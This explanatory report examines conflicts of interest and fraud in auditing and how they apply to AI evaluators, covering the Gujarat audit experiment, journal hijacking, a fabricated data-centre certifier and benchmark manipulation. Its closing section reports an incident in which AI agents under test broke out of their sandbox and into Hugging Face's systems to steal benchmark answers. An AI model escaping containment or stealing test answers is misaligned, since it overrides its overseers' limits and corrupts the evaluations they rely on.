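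Suppose that 200 companies each have one serious problem that they don't fix. Half hire strict auditors, who find 80% of such problems, and half hire lenient ones, who find 40%. In the first year the auditors find 120 of the 200 problems. Every company that gets a bad report then switches to the other kind of auditor. The strict auditors lose 80 clients and gain 40, so they start the second year with 60 clients while the lenient ones have 140. This time the auditors find only 104 problems, even though none of them has lied or changed its methods. If all the companies learned which auditors were strict and avoided them, the number would fall to 80.

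Real auditors would probably notice which auditors were attracting clients, and some would become more lenient to keep their own. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

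Authors pay journals too, but a journal that charges 1,000 authors $200 each loses 0.1% of its fees by rejecting one. An auditor with five equally large clients loses 20% of its income if one leaves. Unlike a journal, an auditor normally gets paid whatever it concludes, but it risks losing the next contract if it reaches an unfavorable conclusion. An AI auditor with few clients therefore has a reason to worry about losing any of them.

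An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a good relationship with a developer to get access to its next model, and may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. This applies even to METR, which takes no payment from developers for its evaluations.

Personal ties between auditors and AI companies are another problem, and changing who pays wouldn't remove them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that he joined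 after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials make the fair points that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to test its models.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

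The written rules look strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off auditors that file false reports. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants eligible for these private audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

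| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, at a flat $900 in the first year |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only for research, near the end | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Did accuracy affect the fee? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew a check was possible, but the staff came unannounced. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

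Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800. The ordinary fee was $480, so auditors who charged it were presumably skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

The repeat checks support this. The first two rows of the table are for particles in the air, and "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

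| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |

Auditors in the ordinary group reported that 7% of particle readings were over the limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

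Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems. These firms reported more violations under the reformed system, in which the plant neither chose nor paid them, so better auditors volunteering for that system can't fully explain the difference.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the survey found no clear change in air pollution.

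The heaviest polluters made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off for a small violation, but usually did one or the other when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

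The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from the health effects of reduced pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment can tell us about AI

Auditors' honesty in Gujarat depended heavily on their incentives, and the ordinary system's licences and compulsory rotation hadn't been enough to keep them honest. The closest match in AI is the market for vendor certificates, which also has many buyers and sometimes fees too low to cover the work. The audit firm that offered DeepDelver two security certifications for less than $2,000 was in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor charging $480.

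But Duflo and colleagues tested all the parts as one package, so the experiment doesn't show that central payment alone would work. They argue that each part depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep a higher fee and do no more work. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that it helped, but the experiment had no randomly chosen group without it for comparison.

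AI audits are also harder to check. Two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. Somebody could likewise rerun a test on a public AI model, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy on such judgments would mean paying them to agree with whoever does the second check.

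There are also few frontier AI developers. If five developers each had one audit a year, and each audit had a 20% chance of being repeated, one audit a year would be repeated on average. Repeating part of every audit would make more sense.

The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. A more truthful AI audit would probably have less effect on a developer that expected no penalty and no loss of customers.

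The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people making the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Didn't Arthur Andersen have a reputation to lose?

A valuable reputation and the threat of lawsuits also give an auditor reason to be careful, but these incentives can fail. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had good reason to worry about both because it was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Yet *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that the firm also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in 2001 destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

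Andersen's punishment came too late to help any of those people. Its clients left, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing was left of the firm. The prospect of such a disaster may have little influence on the people who deal with a client, because they benefit from that client's fees every year, while the whole firm bears a loss that may never come.

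One failure doesn't show that reputation is useless, since nobody can count the frauds it has prevented. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American history shows it isn't reliable there either.

AI auditors could end up with the same mix of roles as Andersen. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the safety controls it is now assessing.

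The US Congress responded to the accounting scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects auditors' work. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

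About two decades later, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in a single year, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. But 46% is high for a licensed and inspected profession that had already been through the Enron scandal.

### Who else could pay?

Philanthropy and payments from developers now fund AI evaluators. An appendix to Brundage and colleagues' proposal lists four basic alternatives, which could be combined. Each would weaken the developer's influence over the auditor but leave some other problem.

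| Who would pay? | Why might the auditor be stricter? | What could still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to care about losses the policy doesn't cover |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold the fee | Politicians can put pressure on the regulator |
| Businesses that use AI for high-stakes work | They suffer if the system fails | Each would prefer that another customer paid |
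| An industry-wide levy | No single developer controls the money | Developers may jointly control whoever spends it |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay auditors deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence. Koivula and Tlaie are less confident about insurers. An AI failure could cause losses in many countries at once, which makes it harder to insure than a car crash, and developers have little reason to buy insurance unless the law makes them liable for the harm.

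Koivula and Tlaie would rather have the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different developer after a set period. However, they want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money, which would give the developers a lot of influence over the fund's original rules.

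Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, according to Curi. This would reverse the usual bias, because a rival benefits from finding faults. But developers are unlikely to accept it, because they would have to let competitors examine their unreleased products.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. The Federation wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to developers. Developers could no longer choose the most lenient auditor, and auditors wouldn't need to please a developer to get their next assignment.

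One weakness of the fees is that developers would opt in to them. If the audits are optional too, developers with something to hide have the most reason to stay out. Customers might become suspicious of a developer that stayed out, but only if most of its competitors had joined. Illinois will make audits compulsory for the largest developers, but it leaves each to hire its own auditor.

**Cost** is a common objection to a body like this. The Cato Institute exaggerates when it complains that the PCAOB can tax every publicly traded company and therefore has a virtually unlimited budget. The SEC must approve that budget, as NTIA notes, and has recently cut it. Large AI developers could easily afford the fees. A contribution of $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 basic audits at the $300,000 to $600,000 each that Brundage and colleagues estimate. The fees are a more serious concern for smaller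 companies. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for them, there will be gaps across the market.

It would be harder to find enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. These groups also specialise in different risks. Apollo mainly tests for deception, while another group, SecureBio, assesses biological risks. A simple lottery might assign experts on deception to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

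The clearinghouse could hold a separate lottery for each speciality or assign teams from several organisations. It could also make assignments last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when an auditor needs time to learn about the client. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would worsen the shortage, especially if they excluded people who had recently worked for a developer. But an auditor with more work than it can handle has less to fear from losing a client, so the shortage may protect auditors' independence for a while.

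An assigned auditor would still need the developer's cooperation. The developer might show that auditor less than it would show a firm it had chosen, and could cite security as the reason. Koivula and Tlaie propose secure environments for sensitive material, a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

### Who controls the body that assigns auditors?

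A government that assigns auditors to companies could send a lenient one to a company it likes and a hostile one to a company that has criticised it. The Federation of American Scientists expects more partisan influence on federal agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions. This is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing, but a federal clearinghouse would still assign them.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. This makes it harder to believe that the centre is independent, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

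It is also worrying that, under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that 26% of inspected audits by the four largest accounting firms had serious deficiencies in the 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been between 14% and 17%.

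The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. It presents this as speculation about a confidential process, and the firms may really have improved. But the public can't tell which explanation is right, so even a real improvement now looks suspicious.

Choosing auditors by public lottery would leave officials less room for favouritism than letting them pick one for each case, although they could still decide which auditors could enter. Publishing the list of auditors, the reasons for any exclusions and the result of each draw would make abuse easier to notice. By contrast, the Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that nobody outside the White House's own scheme for evaluating models knows who the evaluators are.

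Independent selection also doesn't help much if the auditor has to check the wrong thing. In Gujarat, the state set the limits that plants had to meet, but developers in Illinois will write many of the commitments that their auditors check. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer that had promised little could pass its audit and then truthfully tell customers that it had no say in choosing the auditor.

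## Could an AI evaluator be impersonated the way journals are hijacked?

Rules about who chooses and pays an auditor only help if the auditor named on a report wrote it. A counterfeit evaluator is a site or document that impersonates a real evaluator or claims to come from one that doesn't exist. Criminals have stolen the identities of hundreds of journals, and US prosecutors alleged that the head of a data-centre company invented an auditor to certify his own building.

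Somebody could do either of these things in AI, but the victim would probably be different. A journal hijacker deceives the author who pays, while a counterfeit AI evaluator would mostly deceive the people who read its reports.

### How a hijacking works

A hijacker first needs a web address, either a lookalike or one that the real journal has let lapse. Anna Abalkina, a researcher at Freie Universität Berlin who tracks these scams, explains in *Journal hijacking* that lookalikes work well against journals that exist only in print, because the fake site is the only one an author can find. They also work against journals in local languages, especially Chinese. The address of the cloned *Chinese Journal of Evidence-Based Medicine* used the same initials as the real one but ended in .net instead of .com.

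A journal's web address can lapse because the journal has closed or because the only person with the password has left. After the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, a fraudulent publisher took over its address, accepted hundreds of papers in different disciplines and got them into Web of Science. An author who checked the address against an old citation would have found nothing wrong.

Next the hijacker copies the journal's identifiers, which takes no skill because ISSNs are public. The blog Retraction Watch keeps a spreadsheet of known clones called the Hijacked Journal Checker. Its first entry is a copy of *Academy of Management Annals* that uses both of the real journal's ISSNs.

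DOIs, the permanent identifiers of individual articles, are harder to fake because a reader can click on one and see where it leads. Some hijackers invent DOIs that start with 12, 16 or 20, although every real one starts with 10. Others reuse the DOIs of unrelated articles, according to Orduña-Malea. A few register real DOIs. Crossref, which registers DOIs, suspended a member called Springer Global Publications, which had cloned the sites of journals from Springer, Elsevier and other big publishers.

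Authors expect a journal to have back issues, but a hijacker's new site has none. Hijackers therefore fill the archive with articles from other hijacked journals or with AI-generated text. Some archives are behind a paywall, and Abalkina thinks this is probably because the articles don't exist.

The hijacker then looks for authors. In an interview with Retraction Watch, Abalkina said hijackers send marketing emails or work with paper mills, which sell manuscripts and authorship and already have client lists. Hijackers also optimize their sites for search engines, and some clones rank above the real journal on Google. Many editors have asked Google to remove or demote these sites, but Orduña-Malea says they got no response.

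When a manuscript arrives, the hijacker accepts it within days and asks for a fee. A hijacked journal with a narrow title may publish papers on any subject, because each one brings in another fee.

### Getting into Scopus

Many authors need their paper in an indexing database, so a hijacker who can get it there has much more to sell. Abalkina calls this step "indexjacking". In *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, she checked the known lists of hijacked journals and found at least 67 that had got into Scopus since 2013.

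| What the hijackers got into Scopus | Journals |
|---|---|
| Their own articles | 33 |
| A link to their site on the real journal's profile | 23 |
| Both | 11 |
| Total | 67 |

In 44 of the 67 cases, Scopus listed articles from the fake journal, so an author who paid to publish there could get the credit that universities reward. In 34 cases, the link on the journal's Scopus profile led to the fake site, so even a careful author who looked the journal up in Scopus before submitting would have been sent to the hijacker.

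Some hijackers got their links into databases by writing to the database managers and posing as the journal's editors, according to Orduña-Malea. A hijacker doesn't need to pass the review that Scopus gives new journals, because the real journal has already passed it.

As of September 2023, 41 of the 67 clones were still compromising the real journals' data in Scopus. Other databases import from Scopus, so the false records had also spread. Abalkina found unauthorised content in ORCID, which keeps researchers' publication records, and in the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research. The count of 67 is a minimum, because she could only look for clones that somebody had already listed.

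### How common is it, and does it pay?

The Hijacked Journal Checker started in May 2022 with just over 100 entries and passed 400 in December 2025. By November 14, 2026, it had more than 450, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

Not all of the 450 fake journals on the list are still in business. Many hijackers abandon a site once somebody detects the fraud, and the list keeps sites that have shut down, partly so that researchers can make sense of bad citations later. Some journals also have several clones. The *Seybold Journal* has five, the most of any. The list leaves out clones that nobody has noticed, so its growth depends partly on how hard people look.

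Abalkina estimates that some hijacked journals with content in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months. She is an expert on the subject, but she also co-founded the checker, and the figure doesn't come from anyone's accounts. Whether the estimate is plausible depends on the fee. Some fake journals charge as little as $25 per article, and at that price a hijacker would need 40,000 papers to make $1 million. Orduña-Malea gives a typical range of about €500 to €2,000 or more. At $1,000 per paper, 1,000 papers would be enough, which seems possible for a journal that can offer a Scopus listing.

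Hijackers mostly choose small, specialised journals that are unlikely to fight back. Large publishers have lawyers, and Springer quickly closed the clone of the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, but their journals are cloned too. In 2024 one fraudulent publisher cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and others, with pages identical to the originals. Someone has since cloned Elsevier's *Journal of Informetrics*, a leading journal on the measurement of science. Abalkina told Elsevier, but the fake site was still running when she gave her interview. She says many hijackers register their sites anonymously and that some registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, won't act without a court decision.

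### An acceptance and a rejection

In early February 2023, a confused author wrote to Sune Dueholm Müller, the editor-in-chief of the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, because she had received both an acceptance letter and a rejection for the same manuscript.

The rejection was real, as Müller explains in *My journal was hijacked*. He had turned the paper down because it didn't fit the journal's editorial policy. The acceptance came from criminals who had put up a website in the journal's name and wanted to charge her for publication.

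The author's university required her to publish two papers in Scopus-listed journals before she could advance, and the episode caused her trouble there. She called it harrowing and said it made her question whom she could trust. Müller thinks researchers at every level fall for these scams because they are less careful when a journal looks authentic and a respectable database links to it.

Müller and Sæbø (2023), in *The 'hijacking' of the Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, report that the hijacking also damaged the reputations of the journal and of authors, and that the criminals used researchers' identities without their knowledge. The editors of a hijacked journal have to answer letters from victims and persuade databases to correct their records.

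Müller found out because this author had heard from both the real journal and the fake one. If she had heard only from the fake one, she would have had an acceptance letter and no reason to write to him. The editors of another journal, *International Development Planning Review*, received puzzling messages about publication fees, which their journal didn't charge. In both cases the real editors learned about the fraud from people who contacted them, so a hijacker with only satisfied customers might have lasted much longer.

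### Who would a fake AI evaluator fool?

An author can submit a paper, pay and see it published online without ever speaking to anyone at the journal. But a frontier developer working with an evaluator has to agree on a contract, arrange access to an unreleased model and discuss the results, often with people its staff already know. A stranger who claimed to work for METR would have to keep up the pretence through all of this, and an invoice would look odd because METR doesn't charge developers.

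The impostor might want access more than money. An email posing as a known evaluator could ask for a login to an unreleased model, or for confidential documents about its safeguards. This would be ordinary phishing, and large AI companies presumably train their staff to expect it. But a developer that regularly gives outsiders special access has to tell real evaluators from impostors every time, and a single mistake could do it far more harm than losing a publication fee.

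A small vendor's position is more like an author's. A start-up that needs a certificate by the end of the month might find a certifier through a search engine, pay online and never meet anybody or learn much about the firm. According to DeepDelver, Delve misled clients about which country their auditors worked in. A client that has never spoken to its auditor might not notice if the auditor were an impostor.

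A criminal could therefore clone a small certifier's website and sell certificates to vendors who are in a hurry. Judging by the hijacked journals, a small certifier with a poor website, or one that works in another language, would be at risk because it might not find out for months, whereas a clone of a famous certifier would soon attract attention.

For larger evaluations, the more likely victim is the reader. A hospital considering an AI product might receive a PDF with the logo of an evaluator it has never dealt with, and it wouldn't know what that evaluator's reports normally look like. The vendor is the obvious forger, because it needs a favourable report to make the sale. It would only need one convincing document and wouldn't have to build a website or an archive or find customers for the fake evaluator.

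| Type of fraud | Who would probably commit it? | Who would be the victims? | Who might notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned certifier that sells certificates | An outside criminal | Vendors that pay, and their customers | The real certifier, if a confused vendor writes to it |
| A forged report in a real evaluator's name | The vendor or developer | Customers, insurers, regulators | The real evaluator, if it ever sees the report |
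| A report from an invented evaluator | The vendor or developer | Customers, insurers, regulators | A reader who looks into the evaluator |

Journal hijackers provide plenty of evidence that the first of these frauds can work, at least in publishing. The best evidence on the third comes from a data centre in Maryland.

### The auditor called Uptime Council

Between 2012 and 2018, the SEC, the US financial regulator, paid a company about $10.7 million to use its data centre in Beltsville, Maryland. In 2024 a grand jury indicted the company's chief executive, Deepak Jain, for major fraud and false statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, Jain created Uptime Council, which purported to inspect and audit data centres. He then allegedly drafted letters in which Uptime Council certified his own data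 centre as Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security.

The name "Uptime Council" resembles that of a real organisation, the Uptime Institute, which administers Tier IV certification, as the trade news site DCD points out. An official who had vaguely heard of the Institute could easily have accepted a letter from the Council without questioning it.

Tier IV requires a data centre to run 99.995% of the time, according to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*. That allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. The SEC had asked only for Tier III or better, but the government alleged that the building didn't meet even that standard. It also alleged that Uptime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the building.

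The SEC had some reasons to be suspicious, because it had problems with security, cooling and power, all of which the standard in the letters was supposed to cover. DCD reports that, according to court papers, SEC staff couldn't view equipment at the site that might have revealed the scheme. SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary by the office that investigates fraud against the agency, reports that Jain still had an employee send the SEC an updated letter from the same entity five years after the first certification.

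Jain denied wrongdoing. His lawyers said that he and his company had fully performed the contract, that there was no evidence of lost or compromised data, and that he looked forward to a trial.

He didn't have one. In January 2026 the case led to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on the charges and normally drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. Jain must pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service. In a separate civil case, he and his company, AiNET, agreed to pay $1.8 million in a settlement that GRC Report says was announced on August 24, 2026. No jury has decided whether the allegations are true.

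It is unclear whether the $1.8 million includes the restitution. If it doesn't, the payments come to $3.3 million, or about 31% of what the SEC paid for the data centre. Jain may not have come out ahead, because the company had costs and did provide a working data centre of some kind. But someone who thought there was a good chance of never getting caught might have found the risk worth taking.

### Why an invented auditor can work

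The SEC employs lawyers and accountants and regulates the firms that audit public companies. Yet if the government's account is right, the SEC relied for years on an auditor that existed only in name. One possible reason is that the certificate was one item among many in a large contract, and the staff who checked it off weren't the ones who knew about data centres.

Something similar could happen when a hospital or a government department buys AI. The buyer asks for an independent evaluation, receives one and files it. Few buyers could name more than two or three AI evaluators, so an unfamiliar name wouldn't necessarily worry them.

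The names of real AI institutes make impersonation harder to spot. The US Commerce Department has had both a Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and Canada has an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. An invented "Council for AI Safety Standards" would sound at least as believable as some of these.

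An invented auditor also has an advantage over a stolen identity because nobody owns the name. Müller had good reason to expose the fake version of his journal, because it was harming the real one. No real Uptime Council existed to complain, and the Uptime Institute might have objected to the similar name only if someone had shown it the letters.

An invented auditor has no record, so a buyer who searches for it should wonder why it has no staff, other clients or earlier reports. Journal hijackers dealt with the same problem by making up archives. Language models have made this easier, because a forger no longer needs someone who can write plausible technical reports.

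In Illinois, a frontier developer would have trouble using an invented auditor, because anyone who read the published report could look up the name. An ordinary vendor that shows its report to a few customers in confidence is much less likely to be caught.

### Forging a real evaluator's report

A vendor could instead forge a report from a well-known evaluator. The forgery would be more persuasive, but anyone could check it by asking the evaluator.

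A forger's risk of being caught grows with the number of people who see the report. Suppose each customer independently has a 5% chance of contacting the evaluator to confirm a report. A vendor that shows a forged report to one customer has a 95% chance of getting away with it. If it shows the report to 50 customers, the chance that none checks is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Forgery is therefore most attractive to someone who needs to win one big contract, as Jain allegedly did, and least attractive to a company that wants to put a badge on its website. A public register of certificates would make checking easier, but customers would still have to consult it.

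The 5% is only an assumption, and the true figure may be much lower for security reports, which customers often request but don't read. It should be higher for an insurer that stands to lose money.

Evaluators' secrecy could also protect a forger. If METR had published every evaluation it did, readers could treat any report missing from its website as a fake. But some AI evaluations are confidential, so a vendor could claim that the evaluator had done the work privately and wasn't allowed to discuss it. The evaluator could still deny having worked for the vendor, but if its contracts stopped it from naming clients, it might feel unable to answer.

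A less ambitious forger might make small changes to a genuine report. The vendor could delete a paragraph about the limits of the tests, replace an old model's name with a new one's, or change "AAL-1" to "AAL-2". If asked, the evaluator would truthfully confirm that it had tested the vendor's product. A customer would find the change only by comparing the altered report with the original line by line, or by getting the report directly from the evaluator.

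Journal hijackers haven't needed to be this subtle, because few people who read a CV ever look at the journals on it.

### Cloned leaderboards and borrowed accounts

Anyone can copy a public leaderboard by saving the page. But a copy would have no obvious way to make money, because a place in the main public rankings is free and there is no normal fee for it to collect.

A fake evaluator could charge developers even if the real one doesn't. *International Development Planning Review* had no author fees, but its hijackers evidently asked for money. A small developer that had never submitted a model before might believe that a well-known ranking charged $500 for testing. Large developers would know better, and many already deal with the leaderboard companies.

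Someone might also use a clone to make money by moving one model up the list. A company that wanted to impress investors could send them a link to a copy of Arena's page that put the company's model in third place. This would be risky, because investors could find the real page in seconds and rankings change so often that the copy would soon be out of date. A fake screenshot would be safer, because the company could say that it showed last month's ranking.

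Someone could also impersonate an evaluator on a site that hosts AI models, such as Hugging Face. They could open an account under a name that closely resembles the evaluator's, copy its logo and post invented test results. An evaluator that had never opened an account on the site would be especially easy to impersonate, because visitors would have no real page to compare with the fake one. Hijackers like print-only journals for the same reason.

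The hijacked journals and the Uptime Council case show how such frauds can work, but neither involved an AI evaluator, so they don't show how often anyone has tried this in AI. A low number of known cases wouldn't be very reassuring either. A fake journal has to advertise to strangers, which gives people like Abalkina a chance to find it. A forged report may go to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, and a customer that discovers the forgery may quietly cancel the contract rather than admit it was fooled.

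## What would a hacked benchmark platform look like?

A hacked benchmark platform would be the real platform, at its usual web address, publishing scores that somebody had corrupted. A buyer who checked the name and address would therefore find nothing wrong. The attacker could have interfered with the organisation, the test data, the scoring code or the website.

Outsiders can break into a platform, or people with a role in it can abuse that role. Both have happened at journals, and in the known cases the abuse of ordinary roles has done far more damage.

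### How journals get hacked

In 2012 somebody obtained Elsevier journal editors' login details and filed positive reviews in the names of established scientists without their knowledge. Elsevier retracted 11 papers from three journals, according to Times Higher Education's *'Fake but well-written' reviews fool publisher* (2012). Retraction Watch reported that the authors didn't seem to be at fault, so it is unclear who wanted the papers accepted. This is a better example of a hacked journal than any Orduña-Malea gives, because the intruder changed the outcome of a review instead of planting links or stealing data.

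A dishonest author can usually manipulate peer review without a stolen password. Journals often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and some authors have supplied email addresses that they controlled. Hyung-In Moon had to retract 24 papers after reviewing his own work this way. By April 2016, Retraction Watch (2016) had counted about 300 retractions for fake peer review. Orduña-Malea points out that once a journal has enough fake reviewers, somebody can sell guaranteed acceptance there.

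The largest known case is Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Paper mills had placed articles in its special issues, which are collections of articles on one theme, often run by a guest editor. In April 2023, Wiley said it had paused special issues, retracted 511 articles and expected to retract about 1,200 more, in a statement carried by UKSG (2023), an association of librarians and publishers. By December, its retractions for the year had passed 8,000. Retraction Watch had never seen that many in a year from all publishers combined (*Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles*, 2023).

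Wiley put its lost revenue at $35–40 million for the fiscal year and decided to drop the Hindawi name. Web of Science had removed 19 Hindawi journals in March 2023, which published half of all Hindawi articles in 2022, according to George Washington University. Honest authors at those journals presumably suffered too.

Hindawi's retractions don't establish who was responsible. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) reproduces a notice that lists six signs of manipulation, including meaningless content, inappropriate citations and manipulated peer review. An article needed to show only one of them to be retracted, and Wiley said it hadn't investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. In August 2026, Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* described another mass retraction for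 manipulated peer review, this time at an Elsevier journal.

### Forty-five editors at PLOS ONE

Some journals name the editor who handled each paper. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used these names to look for editors who had accepted suspiciously many bad papers.

Researchers examined 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors at *PLOS ONE*. For each editor, they compared the number of accepted articles that were later retracted with the number expected by chance, allowing for how common retractions were in each year. They repeated the test with articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a site where researchers mostly report problems in published papers. Testing 18,329 editors would flag some by chance, so they set the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5%.

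The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments, with some overlap. Richardson and colleagues also looked for people whose own papers went to flagged editors unusually often. This gave them 45 suspicious editors in all.

| | The 45 flagged editors | All other editors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of editors | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| Share of published articles | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Share of retracted articles | 30.2% | 69.8% |
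| Retractions per 1,000 articles | About 59 | About 2 |

The difference in the last row, calculated from the paper's totals, is partly a result of the method, since retractions were one reason for flagging an editor. The connections between the editors are harder to explain as innocent. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, with members in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another between 2020 and 2023, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted. *PLOS ONE* supposedly assigns editors at random, but authors can recommend one.

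Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether paper mills were paying these editors or the editors were doing each other favours. They found a similar pattern at the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised articles, where 53 editors accepted unusually many papers that Hindawi later retracted.

They also followed a business called ARDA, which lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third (13) of the 39 Scopus journals on the 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site in May 2021 and later replaced them with new ones. Removing a corrupted journal from a database therefore doesn't put the seller out of business.

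The number of suspected paper-mill articles has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubles every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues concede that people may simply be looking harder for them.

*PLOS ONE* has thousands of editors, so a few dishonest ones can corrupt only part of it. A benchmark may use a single scoring program and a single set of answers for every model, so either is a more valuable target than any one editor.

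### Stealing the answers

Someone with a copy of a benchmark's answers can get a higher score without altering anything on the platform. In July 2026, AI models at OpenAI broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a benchmark.

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that researchers from Berkeley and three other institutions had created from real flaws in popular software. Simon Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agent broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and many benchmark builders keep their data there.

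Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, came out before the company knew whose model had attacked it. The company reported what the intruder had reached and what appeared to be untouched:

- The intruder had access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services.
- It had moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.
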